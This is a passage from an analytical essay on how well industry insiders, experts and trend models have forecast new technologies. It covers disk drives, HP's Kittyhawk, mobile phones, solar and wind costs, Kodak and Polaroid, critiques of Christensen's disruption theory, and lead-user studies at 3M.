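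Like Christensen's case studies, the comparison covers only designs that had caught on, so it leaves out cases where people were right to ignore a design that failed. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), his earlier history of the business, mentions many designs that did not catch on, though other scholars dispute parts of that history. Alpha Data spent more than a decade trying to sell an unusual 14-inch drive, and Syquest's 3.9-inch removable cartridge stayed in a small niche.

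Disk/Trend's forecasts were not always accurate in established markets either. In its 1992 report, it forecast that total shipments of rigid drives would rise from 32.6 million in 1991 to 52.4 million in 1995. A year later it put shipments at 43.9 million for 1992 and 48.7 million for 1993, so most of the expected four-year increase had come in two years. The 1992 report also included a forecast that 3.5-inch drives would start to decline by 1995 because of competition from smaller drives, but in the 1993 report Disk/Trend expected them to still be growing in 1996. In this case, its analysts had been too quick to expect the established design to decline.

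### Hewlett-Packard's Kittyhawk

Hewlett-Packard made a much more expensive mistake about small drives. In 1991 employees of its disk-drive division in Boise, Idaho, conceived a 1.3-inch drive called Kittyhawk. The division had sales of about $600 million and the parent company about $20 billion, so executives insisted that the new drive bring in $150 million a year within three years. At the launch price of $250, that meant selling 600,000 drives a year.

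The team thought it had found a large enough market in personal digital assistants, the handheld computers that several companies were about to launch. It researched that market as a careful company should. Its marketers got to know senior executives at Motorola, AT&T, IBM, Apple, Microsoft, Intel and many smaller firms, and a market research firm also forecast substantial demand. In about a year, the engineers built what these customers wanted, a drive that held 20 megabytes and could survive a three-foot fall onto concrete.

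The handheld computers sold poorly, and so did Kittyhawk. Hewlett-Packard had projected sales of 700,000 drives in two years. A common estimate of actual sales is 160,000, while StorageNewsletter put the number at no more than about 50,000. Hewlett-Packard withdrew the drive in 1994. According to Tech Monitor, it explained that the target markets had not developed as far as "the company and industry analysts expected".

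All the computer firms the team consulted had invested heavily in handheld computers. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they were all counting on the same product to succeed. The sales target probably pushed the forecast higher, since only a very large forecast could justify the project. In this case, an established company listened to leading firms in its industry, and the result was a false alarm.

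According to Christensen, the most important buyers were makers of Japanese word processors, small cash registers, electronic cameras and industrial scanners, none of which had been in the original plans. Makers of video game consoles later asked for very large quantities at about $50 a drive, and 10 megabytes would have been enough for them. But Hewlett-Packard had already paid for features such as the shock sensor, and management had no money or patience left for a redesign.

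Other accounts complicate this story slightly. StorageNewsletter says the company was also counting on sales for cameras, cars, fax machines, printers and factory equipment. *The Kittyhawk Hard Drive*, from Hewlett-Packard's archive, says the company designed the drive with gaming systems in mind, among other uses. Kittyhawk also lost some of its expected sales to larger-capacity 1.8-inch drives and faster flash memory cards, and Hewlett-Packard put a 1.8-inch drive in its own OmniBook portable. The company did misjudge demand, but it seems to have thought of more uses than Christensen credited it with.

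The same chapter of Christensen's book describes an entrant that forecast no better. In 1959 Honda sent three employees to Los Angeles to sell a powerful motorcycle, designed after its research showed that Americans wanted size and speed for long road trips. The engines leaked oil and the clutches wore out. The employees had also brought small delivery bikes for getting around the city, and one of them began riding his in the hills to work off his frustration. People who saw the bikes asked where they could buy one, but when a buyer from the retailer Sears tried to order some, Honda ignored the opportunity. Honda had no existing American business to protect, yet it still missed the market it later dominated.

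### AT&T and the 900,000 mobile phones

AT&T had expected too much of the Picturephone, but it "wildly underestimated the demand for cellphones", as the IT History Society notes. The evidence usually cited is a forecast from the early 1980s that there would be only 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000.

Two versions of the forecast differ on who made it and what it covered. Sisodia, a business professor at George Mason University, wrote in about 1994 that AT&T's own Bell Laboratories had predicted 900,000 users in the United States. The newsletter So What? gives the now more popular version, in which AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey, which put the world market at 900,000. The original study does not seem to be in circulation, so neither version can be confirmed. Sisodia's deserves somewhat more weight because he wrote only about a decade after the forecast.

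Both numbers were far too low. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported that the United States passed one million subscribers less than four years after commercial service began in October 1983. The story shows that the inventors of cellular telephony underrated their own invention only if Bell Laboratories made the forecast. If McKinsey made it, the mistake came from outsiders AT&T had asked for advice.

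The evidence is better for the industry as a whole. Kelly's *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, from about 1996, reviews what he called "a decade of getting it wrong". Kelly, who was head of operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found that equipment suppliers, network operators and specialist consultancies had all consistently underestimated the market. The world had some 55 million mobile users at the end of 1994 and probably just under 80 million a year later.

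Kelly blamed the forecasters' error on the shape of the growth curve. They expected growth to speed up and then gradually slow, as it does in most consumer markets. In almost every country, it instead slowed and then surged again from early 1993, leaving forecasts only two years old "hopelessly out of date". The surge came with digital networks in Germany, looser capacity limits in Hong Kong, new competitors and lower prices in the Philippines, and new demand from ordinary households in Sweden. Ignorance and hostility do not explain the error, because these forecasters knew about mobile phones and mostly stood to gain from selling them.

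Forecasters got closer once they had a record of growth to work from. In 1995, the consultancy EMCI predicted more than 60 million American cellular subscribers by 2000, according to RCR Wireless. The country passed 60 million mobile subscribers about two years early, so the forecast was still too cautious, but it was about the right size.

### Solar, wind and the experts who priced them

Energy provides a fuller test because researchers have forecast the same costs repeatedly, and most of their errors have been overestimates. According to Altiorem's summary, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a 2022 paper by Way and colleagues, argues that traditional energy models systematically underestimated how fast renewable sources would spread and overestimated their cost. Many projections are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*,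 especially for solar panels and for batteries, the most expensive part of an electric car.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether experts or simple statistical models had forecast energy technology costs better. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask for a range of possible costs as well as a best guess. The researchers used four models, based only on past data, to make forecasts as if from various earlier years. They then compared both kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for the six technologies that had enough data.

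The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers worked. Each forecast also had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost about 90% of the time. The experts were too pessimistic and also too confident, since their ranges contained the true cost much less often than the models' ranges did.

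The models' forecasts were also too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would have affected several technologies at once. Six related technologies over at most ten years are therefore a smaller sample than they seem, and the researchers warn against concluding that models are generally better than experts.

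Wind power shows a similar pattern. In the five years after a 2015 survey of experts, costs fell much faster than the experts had predicted. Experts lowered their forecasts only after this fall. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts predicted future costs 50% below those predicted in 2015.

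The solar and wind errors fit poorly with the theory that insiders rely too much on extrapolation, since the experts would have done better by extrapolating more. Gambhir, who studies projections of energy costs, offered Quartz a social explanation: experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years. Yet Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that the costs of solar modules and of the rest of a solar installation have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. At that rate, costs fall by about 72% in ten years (1 − 0.88^10), only slightly less than the 80% in Gambhir's example.

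### When a trend beats an expert

These models rely mainly on two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law is that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting (forecasting later costs from earlier data alone). Wright's law did best, though Moore's law usually gives similar results.

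Moore's law and Wright's law are similar because production of these technologies has tended to grow exponentially. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production. If production doubles every two years, cost falls by about 10.6% a year, and nobody could tell from prices alone which law applied. If growth then slows and production doubles only every five years, Wright's law implies a fall of only 4.4% a year, while Moore's law still implies 10.6%.

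Forecasters will eventually have to choose between Moore's law and Wright's law for solar power, because the two laws' forecasts diverge when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law.

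A great advantage of such models is that people can measure how wrong they tend to be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) makes this case against expert opinion, whose accuracy is very hard to assess. Suppose the logarithm of a cost drifts downwards at a steady average rate, with independent yearly surprises of typical size K. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data and looks h years ahead, the typical error is

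K × √(h + h²/m)

With K at 0.15 and 20 years of data, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is 0.58, or a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. With five years of data, the factor is about 2.3. Trend forecasts are therefore most useful for technologies with a long record, but even those forecasts need a wide error range.

A forecast can also depend on which trend the forecaster extends. The price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If turbines make up $60 of every $100, the total cost at first falls by 2.4% a year. Extending that rate for 50 years gives a cost of about $30. Treating the two parts separately gives about $48, because the other $40 stays the same. Using this kind of reasoning, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour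 while solar keeps getting cheaper.

There may be too little data on a young technology to choose between models of its costs. *The structure of technological learning* found that equally defensible models of electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, gave very different costs even with the same assumed rate of learning.

Experts may be more useful here if they assess a technology's design instead of forecasting its future. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must vary from site to site, both of which they can judge reliably. Researchers then look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In a check on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

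Extending past trends doesn't help much with a market that has no past sales. The price of disk storage fell by about 5% a quarter for more than twenty years, so anyone who extended that trend would have forecast the price very well. But Disk/Trend could not have used it to predict that the largest early market for 1.8-inch drives would be portable heart monitors.

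## Studies of established firms facing new technologies

Disk/Trend's figures describe what an industry expected, which may differ from what any one company in it believed. Digital photography provides better evidence of what individual companies believed. Firms from several industries began making digital cameras at about the same time, and researchers have since studied the papers of Kodak, the best-known company harmed by the technology.

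### What 83 firms thought a digital camera was

In *The influence of prior industry affiliation on framing in nascent industries*, Benner and Tripsas (2012) studied the digital cameras that firms introduced from 1991 to 2006. At the start, it was very unclear what a digital camera should do or look like. The main firms came from photography, computing and consumer electronics. According to strategy+business' *The Shaping of New Product Features*, which summarises an earlier version of the paper, Benner and Tripsas recorded the features of all 682 mass-market models that 83 firms introduced in the United States. The features included high resolution, optical zoom, removable storage, a display screen, video and editing software.

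Firms from the same industry tended to choose the same features at about the same time, and they copied one another. Photography firms at first treated the digital camera as a version of the point-and-shoot film camera. They were the first to offer high resolution, optical zoom and removable storage, but fewer than half of them sold a camera that could record short films before 2001. Consumer electronics firms, which already made camcorders, introduced video two years earlier and also led on screens. Computer makers saw the camera largely as an extension of the PC. They introduced editing software and webcam functions, but lagged on resolution, zoom and video. As firms gained experience with a feature, their old industry influenced them less.

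This is direct evidence that a firm's previous business shapes its idea of a new product. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, because a firm's products also depend on what it can make. A camcorder company had engineers who understood video, so it could have added video first even if it expected no more demand for it than Kodak did. In that case, the old industry's influence would weaken as firms learned new skills, whether or not experience also changed their beliefs.

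Two of the three groups were new to photography, and they were as predictable as the photographers, which counts against the view that newcomers see more clearly. Newcomers to one industry usually have a background in another. Someone planning a digital camera in 1995 would have learned more by asking people from all three industries than by replacing the photographers with computer engineers.

### Kodak and Polaroid

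Kodak, the standard example of a company that technology took by surprise, built the first portable digital camera itself. Its engineer Steve Sasson finished the prototype in 1975, using a type of image sensor that Bell Labs had developed. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it, according to *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), which draws on company documents and interviews with 27 decision-makers. Managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television screen, and they objected to the low resolution and high cost.

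By 1978, Kodak had forecasts that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras caught up with film cameras in sales in 2002. If we take the middle of the predicted decade, 2005, as the forecast date, the error was about three years over a 27-year horizon, which would easily pass the 30% test that Mullins used.

Kodak's spending suggests that its leaders took the forecast seriously, though one good forecast in a company with well over 100,000 employees wouldn't prove this by itself. From the early 1980s, Kodak spent about a third of its research budget on digital technologies. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it introduced a digital camera for professionals at $20,000 to $25,000, and it sold 974 of them by 1994. In 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

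Kodak's market forecasts were much worse, and several of them were too optimistic. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, expected the digital business to start breaking even in 1997. It lost $440 million that year. "We thought that digital would come fast," Fisher said later. Kodak and four Japanese companies also developed the Advanced Photo System, a new film format with some digital features, to use the time left before digital cameras became competitive. They expected to sell eight million Advanced Photo System cameras in 1997 and sold fewer than half that. Kodak's last large bet was on home printers, partly because the industry forecast that people would print more of their digital pictures. Kodak ran short of cash and sought bankruptcy protection in 2012.

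Vinokurova and Kapoor reject the usual explanation that Kodak was too slow to change. In their account, film was so profitable that no digital product could match it, and film sales kept growing while Kodak was losing money on digital cameras. They found the clearest case of inertia in photocopiers. Kodak brought out an excellent copier in 1976 but held back from building a national sales force, partly because copier companies leased their machines and charged by the copy, whereas Kodak was used to selling through dealers.

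The interviewees had spent an average of 24 years at Kodak and had some reason to remember it as far-sighted, but the documents support much of what they said. Managers worried about losing film sales, which shows that they saw the threat. In the 1950s, the founding director of the research laboratories told colleagues working on copiers that he hated to see them doing it because their work would help others displace film.

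Polaroid is a better example of a mistaken belief. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied its response to digital imaging. According to Danneels's summary of their account, senior managers believed that technology came first, so Polaroid invested heavily in digital research and became very good at it. But they also believed that the company could make money only on film and not on cameras, which severely held back its attempts to sell what the researchers had developed. Polaroid's managers foresaw the technology but kept their old assumption about how a photography company makes money.

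They weren't entirely wrong about cameras, though. Kodak's consumer digital cameras did not make a profit until the second half of 2003, and then earned too little to save the company. Fujifilm survived mainly by applying its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to coatings, cosmetics and document processing. It barely recoups the cost of making cameras, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. An outsider who told Polaroid in 1990 to invest only in digital cameras would have been right about the future of photography, but the advice might still have bankrupted the company.

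Danneels's 2004 article is a small example of the risk of judging such cases too early. It listed Kodak among the established firms that had adapted successfully, and said that Kodak and Fuji dominated the digital camera industry.

### Who introduces radical products

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, examined how common such failures are. They started with types of consumer durables and office products that had sold more than a million units in 1994, and looked for the most significant innovations in each since 1850. Three experts rated every innovation on two nine-point scales, one for how different its technology was from the previous product's and one for how much more it offered customers. The researchers found reliable information on 64 innovations, of which 53 scored high enough to count as radical. They then checked whether the firm that first sold each one had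 also been selling the previous generation of products.

Established firms introduced 47% of the radical innovations, and newcomers introduced the other 53%. The established firms' share rose from 27% before the Second World War to 74% after it. The postwar sample is small, since the published percentages imply that established firms introduced 17 of 23 innovations. If established firms and newcomers had been equally likely to introduce each innovation, a split at least that uneven would have occurred by chance about 3.5% of the time.

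An even split would already have been a good result for established firms, because there are so few of them. Suppose five firms make typewriters and a hundred others could plausibly invent a replacement. If each group produces half of the replacements, a typewriter maker is 20 times as likely to produce one as an individual outsider. Chandy and Tellis make a similar point about size. Firms with 2,500 or more employees never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers in the period they could check, yet large firms introduced 42% of the radical products.

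Established watchmakers differed widely in how quickly they adopted quartz technology. Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, sold the first analogue quartz watch in 1969 after having two of its divisions compete on the technology. Hamilton introduced the first digital quartz watch. A third firm, a dominant Swiss producer, did not introduce quartz watches until late in the product's life cycle. All three worked in the same industry, so an explanation based on how insiders think has to account for why only one of them was late.

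This study undermines the claim that established firms can think only of small improvements, but it does not directly test Christensen's narrower theory. It counts products that were substantially better for customers, while his theory is about products that start out worse. It also records which firm sold each product first, and that firm may lose the market later.

Other studies support the view that people have exaggerated the weakness of established firms. Nearly all the dominant American television makers had previously been dominant radio makers, according to research that Danneels cites. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* reports that J.P. Eggers, a management professor at New York University, has found that established firms are more likely than smaller ones to pursue technological opportunities and to succeed.

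In *Demystifying Disruption* (2011), Sood and Tellis examined 36 technologies in seven markets. They criticized the theory of disruption for its circular definitions, limited evidence and lack of a predictive model, and proposed their own testable model. In a 2014 summary for managers, they described a company's chances of being disrupted as "rather low", but high enough to justify watching for new technologies. Journalists have often overestimated disruption. *Does Technology Disruption Always Mean Industry Disruption?* (2008) identifies several technologies that the media called disruptive but that failed to displace the leading firms.

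### The disk-drive evidence

Christensen built his theory on disk drives, so challenges to that evidence matter most. In a 2000 history of the industry that Danneels discusses, McKendrick, Doner and Haggard found that entrants clearly displaced established firms in only one transition, the move to 5.25-inch drives. King and Tucci found that firms with more experience of earlier drives were more likely to enter new markets, not less. Chesbrough found the same, though the experienced firms entered later. He also found that established firms lost their lead in the United States but kept it in Japan, where engineers changed employers less readily and start-ups had less venture capital. A way of thinking shared by all insiders would not explain that difference.

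Danneels points out, in Christensen's defence, that King and Tucci, as well as Chesbrough, measured whether firms entered new markets and stayed in business. Christensen claimed that established firms lost their leadership, and a firm can enter a market, survive and still fall from first place to fifth.

It can also be hard to say which firms were established. Christensen's 1993 history, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, names Conner Peripherals and Quantum as the two pioneers of the 3.5-inch drive. Quantum had been one of the most successful makers of 8-inch drives but missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely. It recovered by absorbing Plus Development, a partly owned subsidiary that used 3.5-inch drives. Plus's executives took over, and Christensen wrote that they and most industry observers regarded the result as essentially a new company. That view is reasonable, but someone who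 counted the company as the old Quantum would conclude that an established firm helped lead the change.

Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, is just as hard to classify, because it failed in one market but survived overall. It was slow to sell 3.5-inch drives and fell to a weak third place in personal computing, its original market. But it bought Control Data's disk-drive business in 1989 and became strong in drives for engineering workstations. Christensen credited the purchase with saving the company.

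The historian Jill Lepore brought these disputes to a wide audience in 2014 with *The Disruption Machine*, a long attack on Christensen in the New Yorker. She catalogued errors and oversights in his main books, but people in the technology business largely dismissed her as a history professor who knew little about managing high technology (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *Apple and the crisis of disruption*), which did little to answer her factual objections.

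A more technical criticism concerns Christensen's best-known graph, which plots the performance of successive drives against time. Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa (2013), in *Is Technological Trajectory Disruptive?*, compared the versions he had published and found that their shape and vertical axis varied. They argue that whether a new drive looks disruptive depends on the choice of axis. Suppose an old drive stores 100 megabytes and takes up 200 cubic inches, while a new one stores 40 megabytes in 40 cubic inches. The new drive is 60% worse on total capacity but twice as good on capacity per cubic inch. They prefer the second kind of measure, and say that the pattern would also stop looking disruptive if the axis accounted for the drives' weight or electricity use.

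Christensen had good reason to use total capacity, since makers of large computers cared about it and had room for big drives. The criticism is a bigger problem for the theory as a forecasting tool, because the hard part of making a forecast in 1980 would have been knowing which measure future buyers would care about.

The disk-drive records contain some evidence on whether established firms failed to see or failed to act. Henderson and Clark's theory implies that engineers used to an old design will handle a new arrangement of the parts badly. Christensen tested this by comparing the performance that established firms and entrants got from the same components, and found no statistically significant difference. The established firms also built the smaller drives, but sold them to the wrong customers. Control Data sold nearly all its 8-inch drives to its existing mainframe customers, and Seagate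 sold most of its 3.5-inch drives to makers of desktop computers instead of laptops. The economist Rebecca Henderson suggested to Christensen that the firms' real weakness was marketing, because they could not find new customers for a new technology.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) offers a different reason for their delay, using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Suppose a smaller drive would earn its seller $60 million in profit a year, but $40 million of that would come from an established firm's older drives. An entrant would gain $60 million by launching it and the established firm only $20 million, so the established firm has less reason to hurry. Economists call it cannibalisation when a firm's new product takes profit from its older ones. But if an entrant is going to launch the drive anyway, the established firm will lose the $40 million whatever it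 does, so it may do better to launch first.

Igami estimated the strength of these incentives with a statistical model of competition. In a 2013 draft of the paper, Igami reported that established firms had a substantial cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to move first, but were still reluctant because of cannibalisation. Cannibalisation explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and entrants. In models of this kind, firms generally look ahead and choose the most profitable option, so the models are not designed to detect a failure of foresight. Igami's result shows that much of the delay could have occurred without such a failure, though mistaken beliefs may have contributed to the rest.

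### Christensen's own cases, checked by experts

Christensen responded to the unfavourable statistics by arguing that the measures were too blunt and that careful study of individual cases supported the theory. King and Baatartogtokh tested the claim about individual cases in a 2015 article for MIT Sloan Management Review. They examined 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used as examples in two books, and consulted at least one expert on each. They did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation, to avoid influencing the answers.

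They asked about four elements of the theory:

| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts disagreed |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were capable of responding | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9%, fitted all four elements, even though Christensen and Raynor had chosen the examples themselves. The low number is mostly due to the second element, which the experts rejected in 60 cases, leaving at most 17 that could fit all four. Some experts also seem to have applied a very strict standard. One asked what it would mean for surgery to exceed patients' needs, and suggested "too little risk of death".

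The third element matters more for judging how well insiders forecast. In 30 cases the experts thought the established firms could not have responded even if they had seen the threat, so those firms' failure is not evidence of how good their forecasts were. Makers of wood products, for example, had no expertise in plastics, and regulation kept American airlines from competing on price until 1978.

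The experts did describe some failures of foresight. Managers of photo-offset printing companies had doubted that digital printing would ever be fast or good enough, and higher-end bookshops had at first underestimated the threat from shops in malls. These cases give some support to the theory's warning about short-sighted managers, but King and Baatartogtokh concluded that the theory does not predict what most companies will do.

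They also found that many of the entrants' victories could be explained more simply by the number of entrants. In at least 30% of the cases, a new opportunity had set off a rush of established firms and newcomers, all trying different ideas. If five established firms and 95 newcomers each have the same chance of finding the best idea, a newcomer will find it 95% of the time. People will then ask why the established firms lacked vision, even though their small number is enough to explain the result.

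### Christensen's own forecasts

In 2015 Christensen and colleagues complained that disruption theory was widely misunderstood, but called it "a powerful tool for predicting which industry entrants will succeed". Christensen's own predictions are one way to test that claim. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower wrote that disk-drive companies were neglecting the 1.8-inch drive in an "eerily familiar" way, and suggested that new competitors would displace companies that kept to the 2.5-inch size. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed. Christensen and Bower replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks judged the market better than they did. By 2015, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more.

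In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead, better X-ray techniques and then magnetic resonance imaging confined ultrasound to specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen was also wrong about Apple. He predicted in 2006 that the iPod would soon be finished, in 2007 that the iPhone would fail, and in 2012 that Apple's tightly integrated phones and tablets would lose to the more modular products of Samsung and Google.

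Elmer-DeWitt reports that several technology analysts, including Horace Dediu, one of Christensen's most prominent defenders, agree on an explanation. The theory came from markets where businesses buy from other businesses and managers choose largely on cost and function. Consumers also care about ease of use, brands and what their friends have. If this is right, Christensen made much the same mistake he attributed to insiders, judging a new product by the performance measures that had mattered in the cases he knew best.

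Critics picked out these failures, so the six industry predictions published in 2004 are a fairer test. Four came out right, but tossing a coin for each industry would do at least that well about a third of the time. The test on Intel's ventures was more favourable, but it did not measure whether established firms had noticed the ventures. To settle the matter, Danneels wanted researchers to spend decades following every technology that came out of a major scientific development, such as genetics, including those that failed.

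Entrants take a risk when they assume that established firms won't notice them. Christensen helped write a teaching case about a start-up developing a camera as thin as a credit card. Its managers knew they could not beat the big camera companies with a similar product, but hoped those companies would ignore a disruptive one. An established competitor noticed the camera, brought out a better one and drove the start-up out of the market.

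## Experiments on whom companies ask for new ideas

We cannot tell from the history of Kodak or the disk-drive makers what would have happened if those companies had consulted different people. A few researchers have come closer to answering this by varying who gets asked, or how, and comparing the answers. Their studies test how people come up with ideas, not the accuracy of long-range forecasts. They are still relevant to why forecasts leave innovations out, because people can't forecast an innovation they haven't thought of.

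### Lead users at 3M

Companies looking for new products usually ask typical customers what they want. In 1986 Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, drew attention to "lead users" instead. *Measuring Lead Userness* (Paulus, 2025) describes them as people who feel a need before most of the market does and expect to benefit substantially from a solution.

The best lead users may be in another market. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) gives the example of brakes. A landing airliner has to get rid of hundreds of times more energy than a car does, and airports cannot put salt or sand on the runway because these would damage the aircraft. The aerospace industry therefore developed antilock brakes, which car makers later adapted.

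3M, the American company that makes Scotch Tape, began using von Hippel's lead-user method in 1996. *Performance assessment of the lead user idea-generation process for new product development* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared the results with those of 3M's usual methods. By May 2000, five divisions had completed seven lead-user projects and funded five of the resulting ideas. The same divisions were funding 42 ideas from ordinary projects.

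A lead-user team had three or four people from a division's marketing and technical departments. They identified important market trends and searched for lead users by asking people with a strong interest in a subject to name others who knew more. They combined what they learned into a product concept and a business plan. Ordinary teams were similar in size and make-up but relied on sources such as market data, focus groups with major customers, and 3M's own laboratory staff.

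| | Lead-user ideas (5) | Ordinary ideas (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty compared with competing products, out of 10 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Originality of the customer needs addressed, out of 10 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Forecast market share in year five | 68% | 33% |
| Forecast annual sales in year five | $146 million | $18 million |
| Estimated probability of success | 80% | 66% |
| Forecast operating profit | 22% | 24% |

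The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. But all five lead-user ideas were for major new product lines, while 41 of the 42 ordinary ideas improved or extended existing lines. If the six ideas for major new lines had been spread randomly among the 47, the chance that they would include all five lead-user ideas would have been about 1 in 256,000.

The ordinary projects did what Bower and Christensen would expect of a company that listens to its customers. Von Hippel largely agrees with them, since customers don't ask a manufacturer for something that would disrupt its own business when they know it is unlikely to make it. He objects only to Christensen's prediction that the users in von Hippel's research would also lead their suppliers to sustaining innovations. Lead users need not be anyone's customers. Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web for use at CERN, the European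 physics laboratory, and had no reason to care which companies it might hurt.

However, the five 3M ideas do not look very disruptive in Christensen's sense. On average they fitted the company's existing distribution channels, factories and strategic plans at least as well as the ordinary ideas did. One cut the time needed to cover a truck or bus with printed film from 48 hours to less than one, a saving that existing customers presumably already wanted. 3M seems to have found big sustaining innovations by asking different people, but it is unclear whether the method would have found a product that its main customers considered inferior.

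The sales figures are also 3M's own forecasts. The researchers reduced them by 25% after comparing some of the company's earlier forecasts with actual sales and finding that they ranged from 30% too high to 13% too low. But those earlier forecasts were presumably mostly for improvements to existing products, and Disk/Trend's record suggests that forecasts for new markets can be much worse. If the lead-user products fell as far short of their forecasts as Hewlett-Packard's Kittyhawk drive did on the common estimate of its sales, each would bring in about $33 million a year, still well above the ordinary projects' $18 million. On the lower estimate of Kittyhawk's sales, each would bring in about $10 million, less than the ordinary projects.

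Another reason to doubt the forecasts is that 3M expected its new lines to sell more than twice as much as its past successes had. The researchers collected figures for 16 major product lines that the same divisions had launched by ordinary means since 1950. Those lines averaged $62 million a year after five years, in 1999 dollars, and the figures for 14 of them were actual sales.

Nobody seems to have published the five lines' actual sales. Von Hippel repeated the forecasts in 2005, and Paulus still cites the 3M study as evidence that lead users' ideas are commercially superior. *3M struggle between efficiency and creativity* (2016), a website's copy of an older BusinessWeek article, quotes von Hippel as saying that innovation projects he worked on with 3M "took a backseat" once the company adopted Six Sigma, a programme for reducing defects and variation. If those included the lead-user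 projects, some of the products may never have had the support the forecasts assumed.

3M also did not assign teams to the two methods at random. According to von Hippel, the researchers looked for differences in the teams' abilities, motivation and opportunities and found no important ones. But the lead-user teams also had special coaching, while the other teams followed 3M's usual practice, so the study cannot separate the effect of asking different people from the effect of the coaching. The researchers also had a stake in the result. Von Hippel had introduced the idea of lead users, and his co-author Mary Sonnack, a scientist at 3M, had helped turn the search technique into an industrial process.

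Counting only funded ideas could also have distorted the comparison. If 3M's managers were as demanding about unfamiliar products as Hewlett-Packard's were about Kittyhawk, they would have funded only those with huge sales forecasts, and the comparison would have left out the rest.

Some smaller studies support the method. In one, 173 users of software for designing circuit boards compared a concept based on lead users' inventions with three others, including the best product on sale. Over 80% preferred the lead-user concept. Hilti, a maker of construction equipment, sold a line of pipe hangers based on a lead-user project, and von Hippel reports that the line was a major commercial success. These projects consulted lead users only within the target market, and he describes the results as mostly next-generation products, not radically new lines.

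### Carpenters, roofers and inline skaters

The 3M teams consulted people who were ahead of the market and often came from outside it. *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation* (Franke, Poetz and Schreier, 2014) reports an experiment designed to isolate the effect of coming from outside. The researchers recruited 71 carpenters, 71 roofers and 71 inline skaters. All three groups need safety gear that is uncomfortable enough for people to leave it off. Carpenters' masks mark the skin, roofers' safety belts dig into the abdomen, and skaters' kneepads restrict movement.

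Interviewers telephoned each participant, described all three problems in random order, and allowed about five minutes for each. Every participant therefore answered once as an insider and twice as an outsider. This design is much stronger than comparing roofers with skaters, because an inventive person would raise both the insider and the outsider scores. Eight experts then rated the 639 ideas for novelty and usefulness in their own field without knowing who had suggested them.

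After allowing for differences such as age and technical expertise, Franke and colleagues found that outsiders' ideas scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on novelty and 0.22 lower on usefulness. Usefulness meant that an idea would help solve the problem and benefit many users. The researchers suggest that outsiders' ideas were less useful because outsiders did not know the circumstances in which people would use the gear.

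These differences are modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an outsider's idea would be more novel than an insider's about 55% of the time, and an insider's would be more useful about 56% of the time. Someone who asked one roofer and one skater about safety belts could easily get the opposite result.

The advantage in novelty matters more to a company that collects hundreds of ideas and develops only the best, because it was almost absent among the least novel ideas but reached 0.41 standard deviations at the 85th percentile of novelty. The disadvantage in usefulness was greatest among middling ideas and too small to detect among the most useful ones. That is also encouraging for such a company, although the most novel ideas may not have been the most useful ones.

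Distance between the fields seemed to strengthen both effects. Carpenters and roofers both work in the building trades, and their ideas for each other's equipment differed less from insiders' ideas than did tradesmen's ideas for skaters' equipment or skaters' ideas for tradesmen's equipment. But the skaters were also, on average, more than ten years younger than the tradesmen, so Franke and colleagues could not be sure that distance was the cause.

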